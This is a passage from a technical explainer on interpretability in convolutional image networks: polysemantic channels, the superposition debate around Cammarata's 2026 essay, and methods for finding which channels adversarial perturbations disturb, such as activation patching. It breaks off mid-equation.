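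CODEC also takes less computation than removing channels one by one. Testing each of the 2,048 channels at the end of ResNet-50 would take 2,048 runs through the image set, while integrated gradients estimates all their contributions in about ten. But the results depend on the baseline, and the intermediate activations may be as unlike the normal inputs to later layers as the zeros in an ablation are. Adding up a channel's contributions over all positions can also hide large effects that cancel out.

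The choice of output matters most when the network misclassifies an image. The largest logit then belongs to the wrong class, so contributions to it show which channels supported the wrong answer. To find channels that failed to support the correct class, we would also need to calculate contributions to that class's logit.

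## Channels that respond to several unrelated things

Labels, ablations and contributions are easiest to interpret when a channel responds to only one kind of thing. Channel 55 of InceptionV1's layer mixed4e seems to respond to at least two, since it responds strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The original description, quoted in the blog essay *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, also includes cat legs. *Zoom In* (2020), an essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues on tracing the connections inside vision networks, made this channel the standard example of a polysemantic channel.

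An activation of 6 on this channel could come from a photograph of a cat or a car. The label "cat" would be wrong for many of the images that activate the channel, and removing the channel might make the network worse at recognizing both cats and cars. If noise lowers the channel's average activation by 10%, the drop could be in its response to cats, to cars or to both.

### How to recognize a polysemantic channel

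The nine top images usually shown for a channel can miss a second kind of response. Suppose 80% of a channel's strongest responses come from cats and 20% from cars. The chance that nine images drawn at random from this group all show cats is 0.8⁹, or 13%. If cars account for 5% of the group, the chance is 63%.

A safer method is to collect a few hundred image patches that strongly activate the channel, represent each one with a model such as CLIP, and group similar patches with a clustering algorithm. Two tight, well-separated groups suggest a polysemantic channel. But the grouping depends on CLIP's measure of similarity, which would separate cats from cars even if the channel responded to a shape that both share.

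If a channel's activation reaches 10 for cats but never exceeds 6 for cars, the top several hundred images may show only cats, so it helps to repeat the clustering on images further down the ranking, including any with negative activations.

Tracing the response back to the previous layer shows whether the two groups have a common cause. Each earlier channel contributes its activation multiplied by the connecting weight, added up over the positions under the kernel. The table gives these contributions for two invented channels, P and Q, on a photograph of a cat and one of a car:

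| Earlier channel responds to | P, cat | P, car | Q, cat | Q, car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fur | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Windscreens | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Lines that spread outwards | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Sum | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |

Channels P and Q have almost the same activations and could have the same top images. In P, the cat and the car activate different earlier channels, and the cosine similarity between the two lists of contributions is only 0.03, so P combines two detectors. In Q, the similarity is 0.98 because the channel detects one shape, outward-spreading lines, that occurs in both cats and cars. The trace depends on the accuracy of the earlier channels' labels, and those channels may be polysemantic too.

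### Do single channels have a special status?

A polysemantic channel is only surprising if we expect single channels to have single jobs. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, doubted that they do. They compared single channels with random directions. A direction is a list of weights $v$, one for each unit in a layer, and the response of the direction to an image $x$ is the weighted sum of the layer's activations $\phi(x)$. For each direction they looked for the images in a set $I$ with the strongest response:

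$$
x'=\arg\max_{x\in I}\ \phi(x)\cdot v
$$

A single unit is a direction with a weight of 1 on that unit and 0 on the others. In networks trained on handwritten digits and on ImageNet, the top images for random directions shared a recognizable theme, just as the top images for single units did. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that semantic information is in the layer's whole space of activations rather than in its individual units.

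The test does not fully support that conclusion. If a layer gives similar photographs similar activations, the photographs furthest out in any direction will tend to resemble each other, so a shared theme among them is weak evidence about the direction. Nobody counted how often the themes were clear, either.

Bau and colleagues used Network Dissection to count the distinct concepts for which the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet had detectors. Rotating the layer's 256 channels reduced that number by about 80%, and partial rotations reduced it gradually.

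The wheel detector from the earlier IoU example shows why. It was active on 500 pixels, including 300 of the 800 that showed wheels, so its IoU was 0.30. If a rotation mixes it equally with a tree detector, perhaps only 250 of the mixture's 500 strongest pixels still come from the wheel channel. If 60% of those show wheels, as before, the mixture shares 150 pixels with the wheels, and its IoU is 150/1,150, or 0.13.

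Channels probably have a special status because the ReLU acts on each one separately. Without the ReLU, the next layer could undo any rotation of the activations by adjusting its weights, so training would not favor one set of directions over another. The ReLU turns activations of 6 and −2 into 6 and 0. If the activations are first rotated by 45 degrees, they become 5.7 and 2.8, and the ReLU leaves both unchanged.

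Even so, a carefully chosen mixture of channels could match a concept better than any single channel, and the superposition hypothesis predicts that many such mixtures exist.

### Three features in two channels

A network with 1,000 channels could represent at most 1,000 concepts if each concept needed a channel of its own. Under the superposition hypothesis, it represents more by giving the concepts overlapping directions. The smallest useful example stores three features (cat faces, car fronts and snow) in two channels, with directions 120 degrees apart:

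$$
f_{\text{cat}}=(0.87,\ 0.5)\qquad f_{\text{car}}=(-0.87,\ 0.5)\qquad f_{\text{snow}}=(0,\ -1)
$$

When an image contains several features, the two activations are the sum of those features' directions. To recover a feature, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching component of that feature's direction, adds the products and applies a ReLU.

| Image contains | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Reading for cat | Reading for car | Reading for snow |
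|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Snow | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Channel 2 is polysemantic, since a cat and a car both give it an activation of 0.5. The next layer can still tell them apart by using channel 1 as well. When only one feature is present, the ReLU removes the negative readings and the feature is recovered exactly. When two are present, each reading is half as strong as it should be, and when all three are present, the information is lost.

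Sharing a channel works well only if the features rarely occur together. If three features each appear independently in 1% of images, two or more appear together in about 0.03% of images, but if each appears in half of all images, that figure rises to 50%. Superposition is therefore more plausible for rare features such as car fronts than for edges and curves, which appear in nearly every photograph.

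The activations in this example come from before the ReLU, which would set the negative ones to zero. Directions can also overlap without negative values. Four channels can store six features if each feature activates a different pair of channels. A later unit that adds the two channels of a pair and subtracts 1 responds only to that pair's feature, as long as the features appear one at a time. Each channel then responds to three features, which can be unrelated.

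A channel can also be polysemantic without superposition. The research note *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways this can happen. In the simplest, the features are at right angles but don't line up with the channels. If cats have the direction (0.71, 0.71) and cars have (0.71, −0.71), both give channel 1 an activation of 0.71. But there are only two features for two channels, and the next layer can read both without interference. The other two are features that the network stores non-linearly and combinations that don't divide into separate features. A channel that responds to cats and cars is therefore not enough to establish superposition. We would also need to find more features than channels, or later weights that read a feature from the overlapping channels.

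### Separating the responses

If the responses arrive by different routes, as in channel P, researchers can divide the channel by route. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) did this in *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs*. They scored each kernel in the earlier layers by its importance to the chosen channel and removed all but the most important. They could also calculate the scores on a selected group of images. For channel P, scoring on the cat photographs would keep the kernels for eyes and fur, and scoring on the car photographs would keep those for windscreens. Preserving the responses to particular images took even fewer kernels than preserving the channel's behaviour as a whole.

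Hamblin's approach needs someone to choose the groups of images. In *PURE* (2024), Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues found the groups automatically. For each of a channel's top images, they calculated how much each unit in an earlier layer contributed to the channel's activation, then clustered the images by these contributions. Each cluster defines a "virtual neuron", which responds when its set of earlier units activates the channel. They applied the method to ResNets trained on ImageNet and used CLIP to judge how similar the images within each group were. Clustering by contributions separated the images better than clustering by activations.

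CLIP is a questionable measure here because it gives a good score to any split between cats and cars, including one that divides a single shape detector like channel Q. A clustering algorithm set to find two groups will also always return two, so it is important to check whether the contributions differ between the groups before treating them as separate features.

Neither method changes how the network classifies images. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the weights so that each concept gets a real channel of its own. A simplified version replaces one channel with two copies. One keeps the connections from the cat-related channels, and the other keeps those from the car-related channels. The next layer applies the old outgoing weight to both.

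Suppose the cat-related channels contribute 7 on a photograph of a cat and the car-related channels contribute 0. The original channel outputs ReLU(7 + 0) = 7, and the copies output 7 and 0, so the next layer receives the same total. If the car-related channels contribute −3 instead, the original outputs 4, but the copies still output 7 and 0. The split therefore preserves the network's behaviour only when the two routes rarely affect each other. Hesse and colleagues designed their algorithm for channels whose concepts produce distinct activation patterns in the previous layer. Visualizations of the new channels were easier to interpret than those of the original.

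### Sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1

Splitting works on one channel at a time, so it can't find a feature that the network has spread over many channels. A sparse autoencoder searches a whole layer at once. Let $h$ be the list of all the layer's activations at one image position. The autoencoder converts it into a longer list $f$ and then tries to rebuild $h$:

$$
f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b),\qquad \hat h=W_d f+c,\qquad \text{loss}=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i
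$$

The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active entry in $f$, so the autoencoder learns to describe each $h$ with only a few active entries. Each entry has its own direction in $W_d$. A good autoencoder trained on the three-feature example would find the three original directions, even though the layer has only two channels.

Gorton applied the method to the early layers of InceptionV1 in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024). Earlier researchers had found channels that detect curves at various angles, but some angles were missing. The autoencoders found curve detectors for the missing angles. They also split some polysemantic channels into features that each respond to one thing.

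The curve detectors are more convincing than a collection of clear-looking features would be, because the gaps had indicated in advance which detectors should be there. But they don't prove superposition. Suppose one channel detects curves at 0 degrees, another detects curves at 40 degrees, and a curve at 20 degrees gives both an activation of 0.5. Describing that curve with two separate entries adds 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 to the second term of the loss, while a single entry for the direction halfway between the channels adds only 0.71. The loss therefore favors creating a 20-degree detector whenever such curves are common, even if the network has no separate feature for them.

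### The case against superposition in InceptionV1

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued that superposition, the explanation he and his colleagues had given in *Zoom In*, was wrong for InceptionV1. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the new essay informal and its claim a working hypothesis. He blames the apparent disorder on faults in the architecture, which overloaded the later layers, and on weak tools, which made those layers look even less coherent than they were.

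His new account treats channel 55 like channel Q. He re-examined its connections to earlier and later channels and the images that activate it, and concluded that it detects a pointed V shape opening outwards. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026), a Chinese news article on the essay, fox faces and some rising flames and jets of water also activate the channel, while soft, rounded shapes usually suppress it.

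Another Chinese report, 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes the changes in method. Cammarata's team adjusted the regularization so that a synthetic image had to activate the network along the same paths as real photographs. They studied what suppresses a channel most strongly as well as what activates it. ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs that older visualizations could include whiskers and fur even when the channel responded to something else. This is consistent with Geirhos and colleagues' finding that synthetic images and photographs of the same class produce very different activations through most of InceptionV1.

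The flames and jets of water are the best evidence for the V shape, since foxes look like cats in many other ways. But examples chosen to illustrate a label test only recall, so the V-shape label could still be too broad. A stricter test would be to mark V shapes in ordinary photographs and check how well their presence correlates with the channel's activation, or to round off the corners of a car's front and measure how much the activation falls.

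*Zoom In* contained a second example as evidence for superposition, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog channels. The original interpretation was that the network stored the car there for later layers to recover. Cammarata says that this is the only such circuit he has seen, and that no later channel recovers the car from it. That is a serious objection, because storing features in overlapping directions is useless if nothing separates them again. 雷峰网 reports that, after tracing gradients and removing connections, his team concluded that the supposed dog channels detect symmetrical objects directly facing the camera, which can include both cars and dogs.

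### Retraining and shrinking the network

When Cammarata and his colleagues first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the channels in its last layer. With an improved architecture but the same training data and model size, he found 99 to 100% of them easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and his essay reports that all of them are broadly interpretable. In smaller versions, one channel responds to many kinds of car, while larger versions have separate channels for specific kinds.

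According to DeepTech深科技, the improved network was a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design, with about as many parameters as InceptionV1. It differs from InceptionV1 in its residual connections (the shortcuts also used in ResNets), kernel sizes and normalization, so the comparison doesn't isolate which change made the channels clearer. It shows that a different network can have little polysemanticity, but not why the original had so much. To investigate this, Cammarata retrained the original architecture, which still produced messy deep layers, and followed its least legible channels during training. He found that they expanded to respond to related things rather than unrelated ones.

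According to 雷峰网, he arrived at the 99% figure by viewing the channels with the improved visualizations. Judging a channel easy to interpret this way is less demanding than predicting its activations on new images, and a viewer who is looking for a common theme will find one more often. Cammarata warns against relying on any single score for how clean a network is, because the score changes with the threshold for weak activations and with what counts as one thing. In a language model, for example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines.

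Some earlier measurements conflict with Cammarata's claim that better-performing models are easier to interpret. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found newer models, including a ConvNeXt, no easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and more accurate models tended to do worse on the later automated score. The results may be compatible, because his comparison covers the last layer and theirs covered units throughout each network. Their tests also measured whether a channel's extreme images look alike, and a detector for an abstract shape could do badly on that measure. Running the prediction test on the last layers of his two networks would show whether people who don't already expect the improvement can see it.

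Cammarata also tried to force superposition by reducing layer mixed3b of InceptionV1 from 480 channels to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. This layer has no shortcut around it, so all the information had to pass through the 10 channels. If a shortage of channels makes networks pack unrelated features together, the effect should have been severe. Instead, the 10 channels responded to broader groups of related features. One channel for curves and rings replaced about ten detectors for curves at particular angles, and two others responded to round shapes in general.

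This is evidence against the idea that a shortage of channels always produces arbitrary mixtures. However, early layers detect curves and edges, which occur together in most photographs, and superposition works badly for features that often occur together. Repeating the experiment in a late layer, where features such as car fronts and bird heads are rare, would be a harder test of Cammarata's explanation.

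### Growth by related steps

Cammarata proposes recursive generalization instead of superposition. During training, a channel first learns one pattern and then adds others, each related to something it already detects. In an example from 雷峰网, a channel that first recognizes rapeseed flowers comes to respond to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would think the combination was arbitrary.

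A long enough chain can connect almost any two things, so the explanation is convincing only when the steps are observed, for instance in copies of the network saved during training that show the channel responding to the yellow objects before the broccoli. Cammarata says he has watched channels grow in this way and that the pattern has held everywhere he has looked. A further test would be to use an early copy to predict what else a channel will come to respond to, then check a later copy.

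Even if he is right, the finished channel responds to both flowers and broccoli, so its activation alone can't distinguish them and a one-word label for it would be inaccurate. Recursive generalization explains how the combination arose and gives a reason to look for intermediate cases.

If, as Cammarata believes, channels are already the network's natural parts, then a second model such as a sparse autoencoder is unnecessary and may introduce structure of its own. He reports that autoencoder features respond to a several times broader range of inputs than single channels do. That is hard to reconcile with Gorton's finding that autoencoders split some polysemantic channels into narrower features, though the two researchers may have studied different layers or autoencoders.

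### Replies from other researchers

The best-known criticisms concern what the essay implies for large language models. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary, collects three of them. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture, since by his estimate more than 99.99% of what happens inside leading models is still not understood. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but said it doesn't significantly change the overall picture. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken his claims too far and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

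The evidence from language models is mixed. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that most neurons in one model have a single dominant role, though they accept that some are polysemantic. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) found that larger models need more neurons for each word or word fragment they process.

None of these replies disputes the V-shape interpretation of channel 55 or the missing reader in the car circuit, so the two cases that made superposition persuasive in vision networks are much weaker than they were in 2020. But two reinterpreted examples and a better architecture don't rule out superposition in the deep layers of InceptionV1 or in other networks. DeepTech深科技 also cautions that the hypothesis has its own theoretical and experimental support.

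The competing explanations of channel 55 also predict different responses to damaged images. If the channel detects a V shape, blur that softens pointed outlines should weaken its response to both cats and cars. If it combines separate detectors for cats and cars, the same blur could remove one response and leave the other almost intact. Averaging over all images would hide that difference, so the change is worth measuring separately for each group of images that activates a channel.

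## Finding the channels that a perturbed image disturbs

Researchers find the channels behind an error by running a network on a clean image and its perturbed version and comparing the activations. A channel's sensitivity is how much its activation changes between the two runs. Its vulnerability is how much that change affects the output when the other channels are held at their clean activations.

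Suppose fog raises the activation of channel A by 2.0 and that of channel B by 0.3, and the network multiplies A by 0.1 and B by 3 to compute the "ship" logit. A's activation changes almost seven times as much as B's but adds only 0.2 to the logit, while B's adds 0.9. If "ship" is the wrong answer, B contributed more to the error, but ranking the channels by change in activation would put A first.

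### How far a first-layer channel can move

In the first layer, sensitivity to an attack has a limit that we can calculate from the weights. If the attack changes pixel value $i$ by $\eta_i$, and no value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the channel's sum at one position changes by

$$
|\Delta s|=\Big|\sum_i w_i\eta_i\Big|\ \le\ \sum_i |w_i|\,|\eta_i|\ \le\ \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|
$$

For a kernel with 27 weights of size 0.1 and a budget of 8/255, the limit is 0.0314 × 2.7, or about 0.085. The attack reaches this limit when it changes every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the sum, as in the earlier edge example.

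An attack can rarely reach the limit at every position at once. Two placements of the edge kernel that are two pixels apart share a column of pixels, weighted +1 in one placement and −1 in the other, so brightening that column strengthens one response and weakens the other. Goodfellow and colleagues noted a similar conflict between classes, where a single perturbation usually can't align with the weights of every class.

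If each pixel value instead receives independent random noise with standard deviation $s$, the sum typically moves by $s\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. With the same 27 weights and $s = 8/255$, that is 0.016, about a fifth of the adversarial limit.

Other corruptions have no such budget, but the weights still determine the shift. Making every pixel brighter by 0.1 leaves the edge kernel's sum unchanged, because its weights add up to 0, but raises the sum of a kernel with 27 weights of +0.1 by 0.27. Blur does affect the edge kernel. If the dark and bright areas continue on either side of the edge patch, averaging each pixel with its left and right neighbours changes the patch's rows from 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 to 0.2, 0.4, 0.6. The sum falls from 1.8 to 1.2, and the activation after normalization falls from 2.5 to 1.3. An attack with a budget of 8/255 could change that activation by at most 0.38.

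All these shifts pass through batch normalization before they reach the next layer. In a trained network, this step multiplies a shift by $|\gamma|/\sigma$, as *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) sets out, so the limit becomes

$$
\varepsilon\,\frac{|\gamma|}{\sigma}\sum_i |w_i|
$$

The factor is large when the channel normally varies little, as *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) notes about normalization in general. Doubling all of a kernel's weights doubles both the channel's sums and their standard deviation $\sigma$, so the limit after normalization stays the same. Large weights alone therefore don't make a normalized channel sensitive.

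### Limits and gradients in deeper layers

A later channel receives activations instead of pixels, so a limit on its change in terms of $\varepsilon$ must account for every earlier layer. Multiplying the worst cases of successive layers gives a valid limit but usually a very loose one, because a perturbation that is worst for one layer is rarely worst for the next. Even limits calculated around individual images can be loose. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) found that the largest of these was about a thousand times the measured rate of change.

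A loose limit may still rank channels correctly. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) calculates a limit for every channel, treating each kernel and its batch normalization as a single step. All channels in a layer share the factor from earlier layers, so their ranking depends only on each channel's own weights and normalization. The test network was a ResNet-18 with a backdoor, meaning that someone had trained it to give a chosen wrong answer whenever an image contained a small trigger pattern. Channels with higher limits tended to be the ones whose outputs changed more when the trigger appeared. Because training created the response to that trigger, the result may not apply to attacks on an ordinary network.

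The input gradient gives a more realistic estimate for a particular image. It records how quickly the channel's activation $a$ changes with each pixel value. For a small budget, the largest change is about

$$
\varepsilon\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_i}\right|
$$

For a first-layer channel before the ReLU, the gradient is the kernel's weights, which gives the same limit as before. In deeper layers, the gradient depends on which earlier channels are active on the image. *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* describes the geometry using a unit's iso-response surface, the set of images that give it the same activation. The gradient is perpendicular to that surface and points in the direction that changes the activation fastest.

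The estimate is reliable only close to the image. A channel whose value before the ReLU is −0.1 has an activation of 0 and a gradient of 0, although a slightly larger perturbation could switch it on. It is therefore safer to take the gradient of the value before the ReLU. Still, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples at almost the smallest possible distance from the image, and that a single gradient step finds them. Their proof doesn't cover trained weights.

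### Measuring the change directly

If the perturbed images already exist, the simplest approach is to record how much each channel changes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, averaged the absolute difference over all $P$ positions in the feature map and over $N$ pairs of images:

$$
\text{sensitivity}_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\big|a_{k,p}(x_i)-a_{k,p}(x_i')\big|
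$$

Taking the absolute value at each position lets this measure detect when a perturbation moves a channel's response from the left of the image to the right, even though the channel's average activation doesn't change.

Raw differences can't be compared between channels because a channel's scale is partly arbitrary. In a network without normalization, we can double a channel's weights and bias and halve the weights that the next layer applies to it. This leaves every prediction the same but doubles the channel's measured sensitivity. Dividing by the channel's standard deviation on clean images removes this effect. A shift of 2 in a channel with a standard deviation of 5 becomes 0.4 standard deviations, while a shift of 0.5 in a channel with a standard deviation of 0.2 becomes 2.5. The second channel has left its usual range, although its raw shift was a quarter as large.

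Zhang and colleagues scaled the difference in another way, dividing it by the size of the clean activation on the same image. They used this ratio to compare an ordinary VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on adversarial images. Under PGD with a budget of 2/255, the ordinary network was 20.6% accurate and the other 72.2%. The table gives the average ratio for the most sensitive channels in the last four convolutional layers:

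| Layer | Ordinary, before ReLU | Ordinary, after ReLU | Adversarially trained, before ReLU | Adversarially trained, after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.72 | 4.48 | 0.12 | 0.97 |
| 11 | 0.91 | 5.84 | 0.20 | 1.12 |
| 12 | 1.09 | 20.60 | 0.32 | 1.08 |
| 13 | 1.48 | 11.11 | 0.23 | 1.78 |

Before the ReLU, the ratio of disturbance to signal rises steadily with depth in the ordinary network and stays much smaller in the adversarially trained one. The jump to 20.60 at layer 12 probably comes more from the formula than from the layer itself. After the ReLU, many clean activations are close to 0, and a rise from 0.01 to 0.2 counts as a ratio of 19. Dividing by the standard deviation over many images gives a more stable ratio.

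With Gaussian noise, the ratio in the ordinary network instead peaked in the third layer, dropped sharply and then rose again. Zhang and colleagues suggest that detectors of simple patterns in early layers are especially sensitive to noise. A list of sensitive channels made with one kind of perturbation may therefore be wrong for another.

The list can also depend on the attacker's goal. When the researchers used PGD to push images towards ten different classes, the early channels that changed most were largely the same each time, but the most sensitive late channels varied with the target class. Averaging over all attacks to make a single list for a late layer would hide this variation. More recent work on repairing networks still starts from such comparisons. *DeepProv* (2025), for example, uses differences in activation values and in how often units are active to find the parts of a network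 that an attack affects most.

### From movement to a wrong answer

A unit's sensitivity is only loosely related to its influence on the output. This can be measured at the last layer, where a unit's contribution to a logit is exactly its activation times its weight. Zhang and colleagues ranked the units that feed this layer in VGG-16 by their contribution to the wrong class on attacked images, and again by sensitivity. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 across the ten target classes, with an average of 0.43.

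Their measure of contribution uses the whole activation, though, including any part the attack didn't cause. A unit with a weight of 1 and an activation of 5 both before and after the attack gets a contribution of 5. A unit with the same weight whose activation rises from 0 to 2 gets only 2, although it is the one that moved the logit. Multiplying the change in activation by the weight, as in the fog example, avoids this problem.

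Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, asked instead how far a unit would have to move to change the answer. They call this quantity sensitivity, but it concerns the effect on the output and so belongs with vulnerability here. For a unit $i$ that feeds the last layer, with $\ell$ for the logits, $y$ for the correct class and $\hat y$ for a wrong one, the required shift is

$$
\Delta_i=\frac{\ell_y-\ell_{\hat y}}{W_{i,\hat y}-W_{i,y}}
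$$

Suppose the logits are 6 for "cat" and 4.5 for "dog", and a unit has weights of 0.2 to "cat" and 0.7 to "dog". Raising its activation by 1.5/0.5 = 3 makes the two logits equal, and any further rise changes the answer to "dog". If the difference between the weights were 3, a rise of 0.5 would make the logits equal.

To test whether these shifts matter in practice, Suri and Evans perturbed images to try to reproduce the output that a shift in one chosen unit would cause. With a budget of 8/255, targeting the unit that required the smallest shift fooled a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10 on 34.1% of images. Trying the top 16 units in turn raised this to 99.9%, the same as ordinary PGD. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, targeting a single unit fooled the network on 98.1% of images with a budget of 4/255.

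These figures don't show that one unit caused each error, because the attack changes the whole image and can move every other unit as well. The required shift is also calculated without checking whether any image could produce it. In the adversarially trained networks, attacks became less successful as the required shift grew, but only for about the first 400 of the 512 units. The remaining units hardly vary across the dataset, so no real image is likely to move them far enough. Finding the channels that cause errors therefore requires applying shifts that real perturbations produce while keeping the other channels fixed.

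### Copying attacked channels into a clean run

Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, developed such an experiment, which they call Adversarial Intervention. It runs the network on a clean image and on the attacked version, and saves the chosen layer's feature maps, $h$ and $h'$. It then replaces a set $\Phi$ of the clean maps with the matching attacked ones:

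$$
h^{\Phi}=m\odot h+(1-m)\odot h'
$$

The mask $m$ is 0 for the channels in $\Phi$ and 1 for all others, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The rest of the network, $g$, then processes the mixed maps. Unlike an ablation, this gives the chosen channels the values that the attack produced.

Coppola and Lee measured the result in two ways:

$$
\text{effect on logits}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert g(h)-g(h^{\Phi})\big\rVert_2,\qquad
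\text{effect on accuracy}=1-\text{accuracy with } h^{\Phi}
$$

Both are averages over images that the network classifies correctly when they are clean, so accuracy starts at 100%. If copying a set changes the "cat" and "dog" logits from 5 and 4 to 4.6 and 4.3, the effect on the logits is $\sqrt{0.4^2+0.3^2}=0.5$, but the answer is still "cat". Measuring the logits can therefore detect damage that doesn't change accuracy. It can also overstate the damage, because adding 2 to both logits gives an effect of 2.8 without changing the answer or the probabilities.

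The main experiments tested only the first convolutional layer of each network and used Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. When applied to whole images, the attack reduced all three networks to 0% accuracy.

| Images | Network | Channels in first layer | Budget | Copied together | Largest reported effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 3s and 7s | 4 convolutional layers | 16 | 0.30 | 7 | accuracy falls by more than 70% |
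| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 16 | 8/255 | 3 | accuracy falls by more than 90% |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | EfficientNetV2 | 32 | 8/255 | 4 | accuracy falls by more than 50% |

Coppola and Lee changed the activations of 3 of the 16 channels in the ResNet-20 layer, trying all 560 possible sets. Most sets had little effect, but the worst lowered accuracy by 98%, even though the other thirteen channels kept their clean activations.

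Copying one channel lowered the ResNet-20's accuracy by at most 19%. Three such losses add up to no more than 57%, so the worst sets lowered accuracy by far more than the sum of their channels' separate losses. We would expect this when a wrong logit has to overtake the correct one to change the answer. If the correct logit leads by 1.5 and each of two channels reduces the lead by 0.9, neither changes the answer alone, but together they do. As with ablation, testing channels one at a time can miss such pairs.

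Coppola and Lee scored each channel by averaging the effect over all the sets that contain it. In the ResNet-20, each channel belongs to 105 of the 560 sets. A harmless channel still scores above zero because some of its sets include vulnerable channels, so the scores are useful for comparing channels but not as absolute amounts. The ranking stayed fairly stable as the sets grew, but with seven channels copied at once, most sets did serious damage and the differences between channels became less clear.

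### Three attacks with similar rankings

Coppola and Lee repeated the ResNet-20 experiment with two other attacks. Carlini and Wagner's attack optimizes the image with full access to the weights, while HopSkipJump uses only the network's inputs and outputs. The average effects of the channel sets on the logits correlated strongly between all three attacks.

The effects on accuracy differed much more. With the two additional attacks, accuracy collapsed only when nearly all the channels came from the attacked image. Coppola and Lee conclude that these attacks spread their perturbations over more channels. It may also be because both attacks search for small changes that only just produce a wrong answer. If the wrong logit leads by 0.1 when all 16 channels come from the attacked image, restoring one channel that added 0.2 to that lead brings back the correct answer.

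The agreement on logits could also come from the rest of the network, which is the same in all three experiments. If later layers amplify channel 7 strongly, almost any disturbance of channel 7 will have a large effect. Adding random noise of the same size to each channel would be a useful control. If the noise produces the same ranking, the ranking reflects how later layers respond to any disturbance rather than what attacks specifically do.

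### Does a large kernel make a channel vulnerable?

Coppola and Lee next looked for a property of the kernels that could explain the ranking. Channels whose kernels had a larger $\ell_2$ norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights) tended to be more vulnerable. They attribute this to larger weights amplifying the adversarial noise more.

This fits the limit derived above, but only before normalization. In a ResNet-20, batch normalization follows the convolution whose output Coppola and Lee copied, so it should cancel part or all of the effect of a kernel's size. The size of the weights relative to the channel's normal variation is a better candidate. Suppose two kernels each have 27 weights of size 0.1 and therefore the same norm. One has only positive weights and responds to brightness, which varies a lot between photographs, so its standard deviation is 0.5. The other has weights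 of alternating sign and responds to fine patterns that are faint in most photographs, so its standard deviation is 0.05. With a budget of 8/255 and $\gamma=1$, an attack can move the first channel by 0.17 after normalization and the second by 1.7.

The evidence for the correlation is also weaker than the plots make it look. Each plot shows every channel's rank once per set size, up to 15 times for the ResNet-20, but the network has only 16 first-layer kernels. Coppola and Lee call for tests on more datasets and models. Comparing the ranking with $|\gamma|\sum|w|/\sigma$ as well as with the norm would show whether normalization affects the correlation.

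*Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* compared the largest 10% of weights in a network with the 10% that affected accuracy most when set to zero. The two groups overlapped by about 25% at most, compared with 10% expected by chance. Disturbing all the largest weights together could lower accuracy by 45 to 80%, yet about a third of them had minimal impact. Size is therefore a poor guide to the importance of any one weight, even though it is informative about a group. A kernel's norm may have the same weakness.

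### Restoring clean channels in an attacked run

Adversarial Intervention is a form of activation patching, a technique that researchers use mostly on language models. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines patching as replacing part of a network's activity with activity from another run. Researchers can copy attacked channels into a clean run to test whether they are enough to cause an error, or copy clean channels into an attacked run to test whether they are enough to correct one.

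Rathi and Yu, in *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, a student project at Stanford University, did the latter in every convolutional layer of InceptionV1. They used PGD to push 256 ImageNet photographs towards randomly chosen wrong classes, which reduced accuracy from 74% to 0%. They then restored one channel at a time and measured how much of the original lead of the correct class came back. With $d$ for the correct class's logit minus the target class's logit, the patch effect is

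$$
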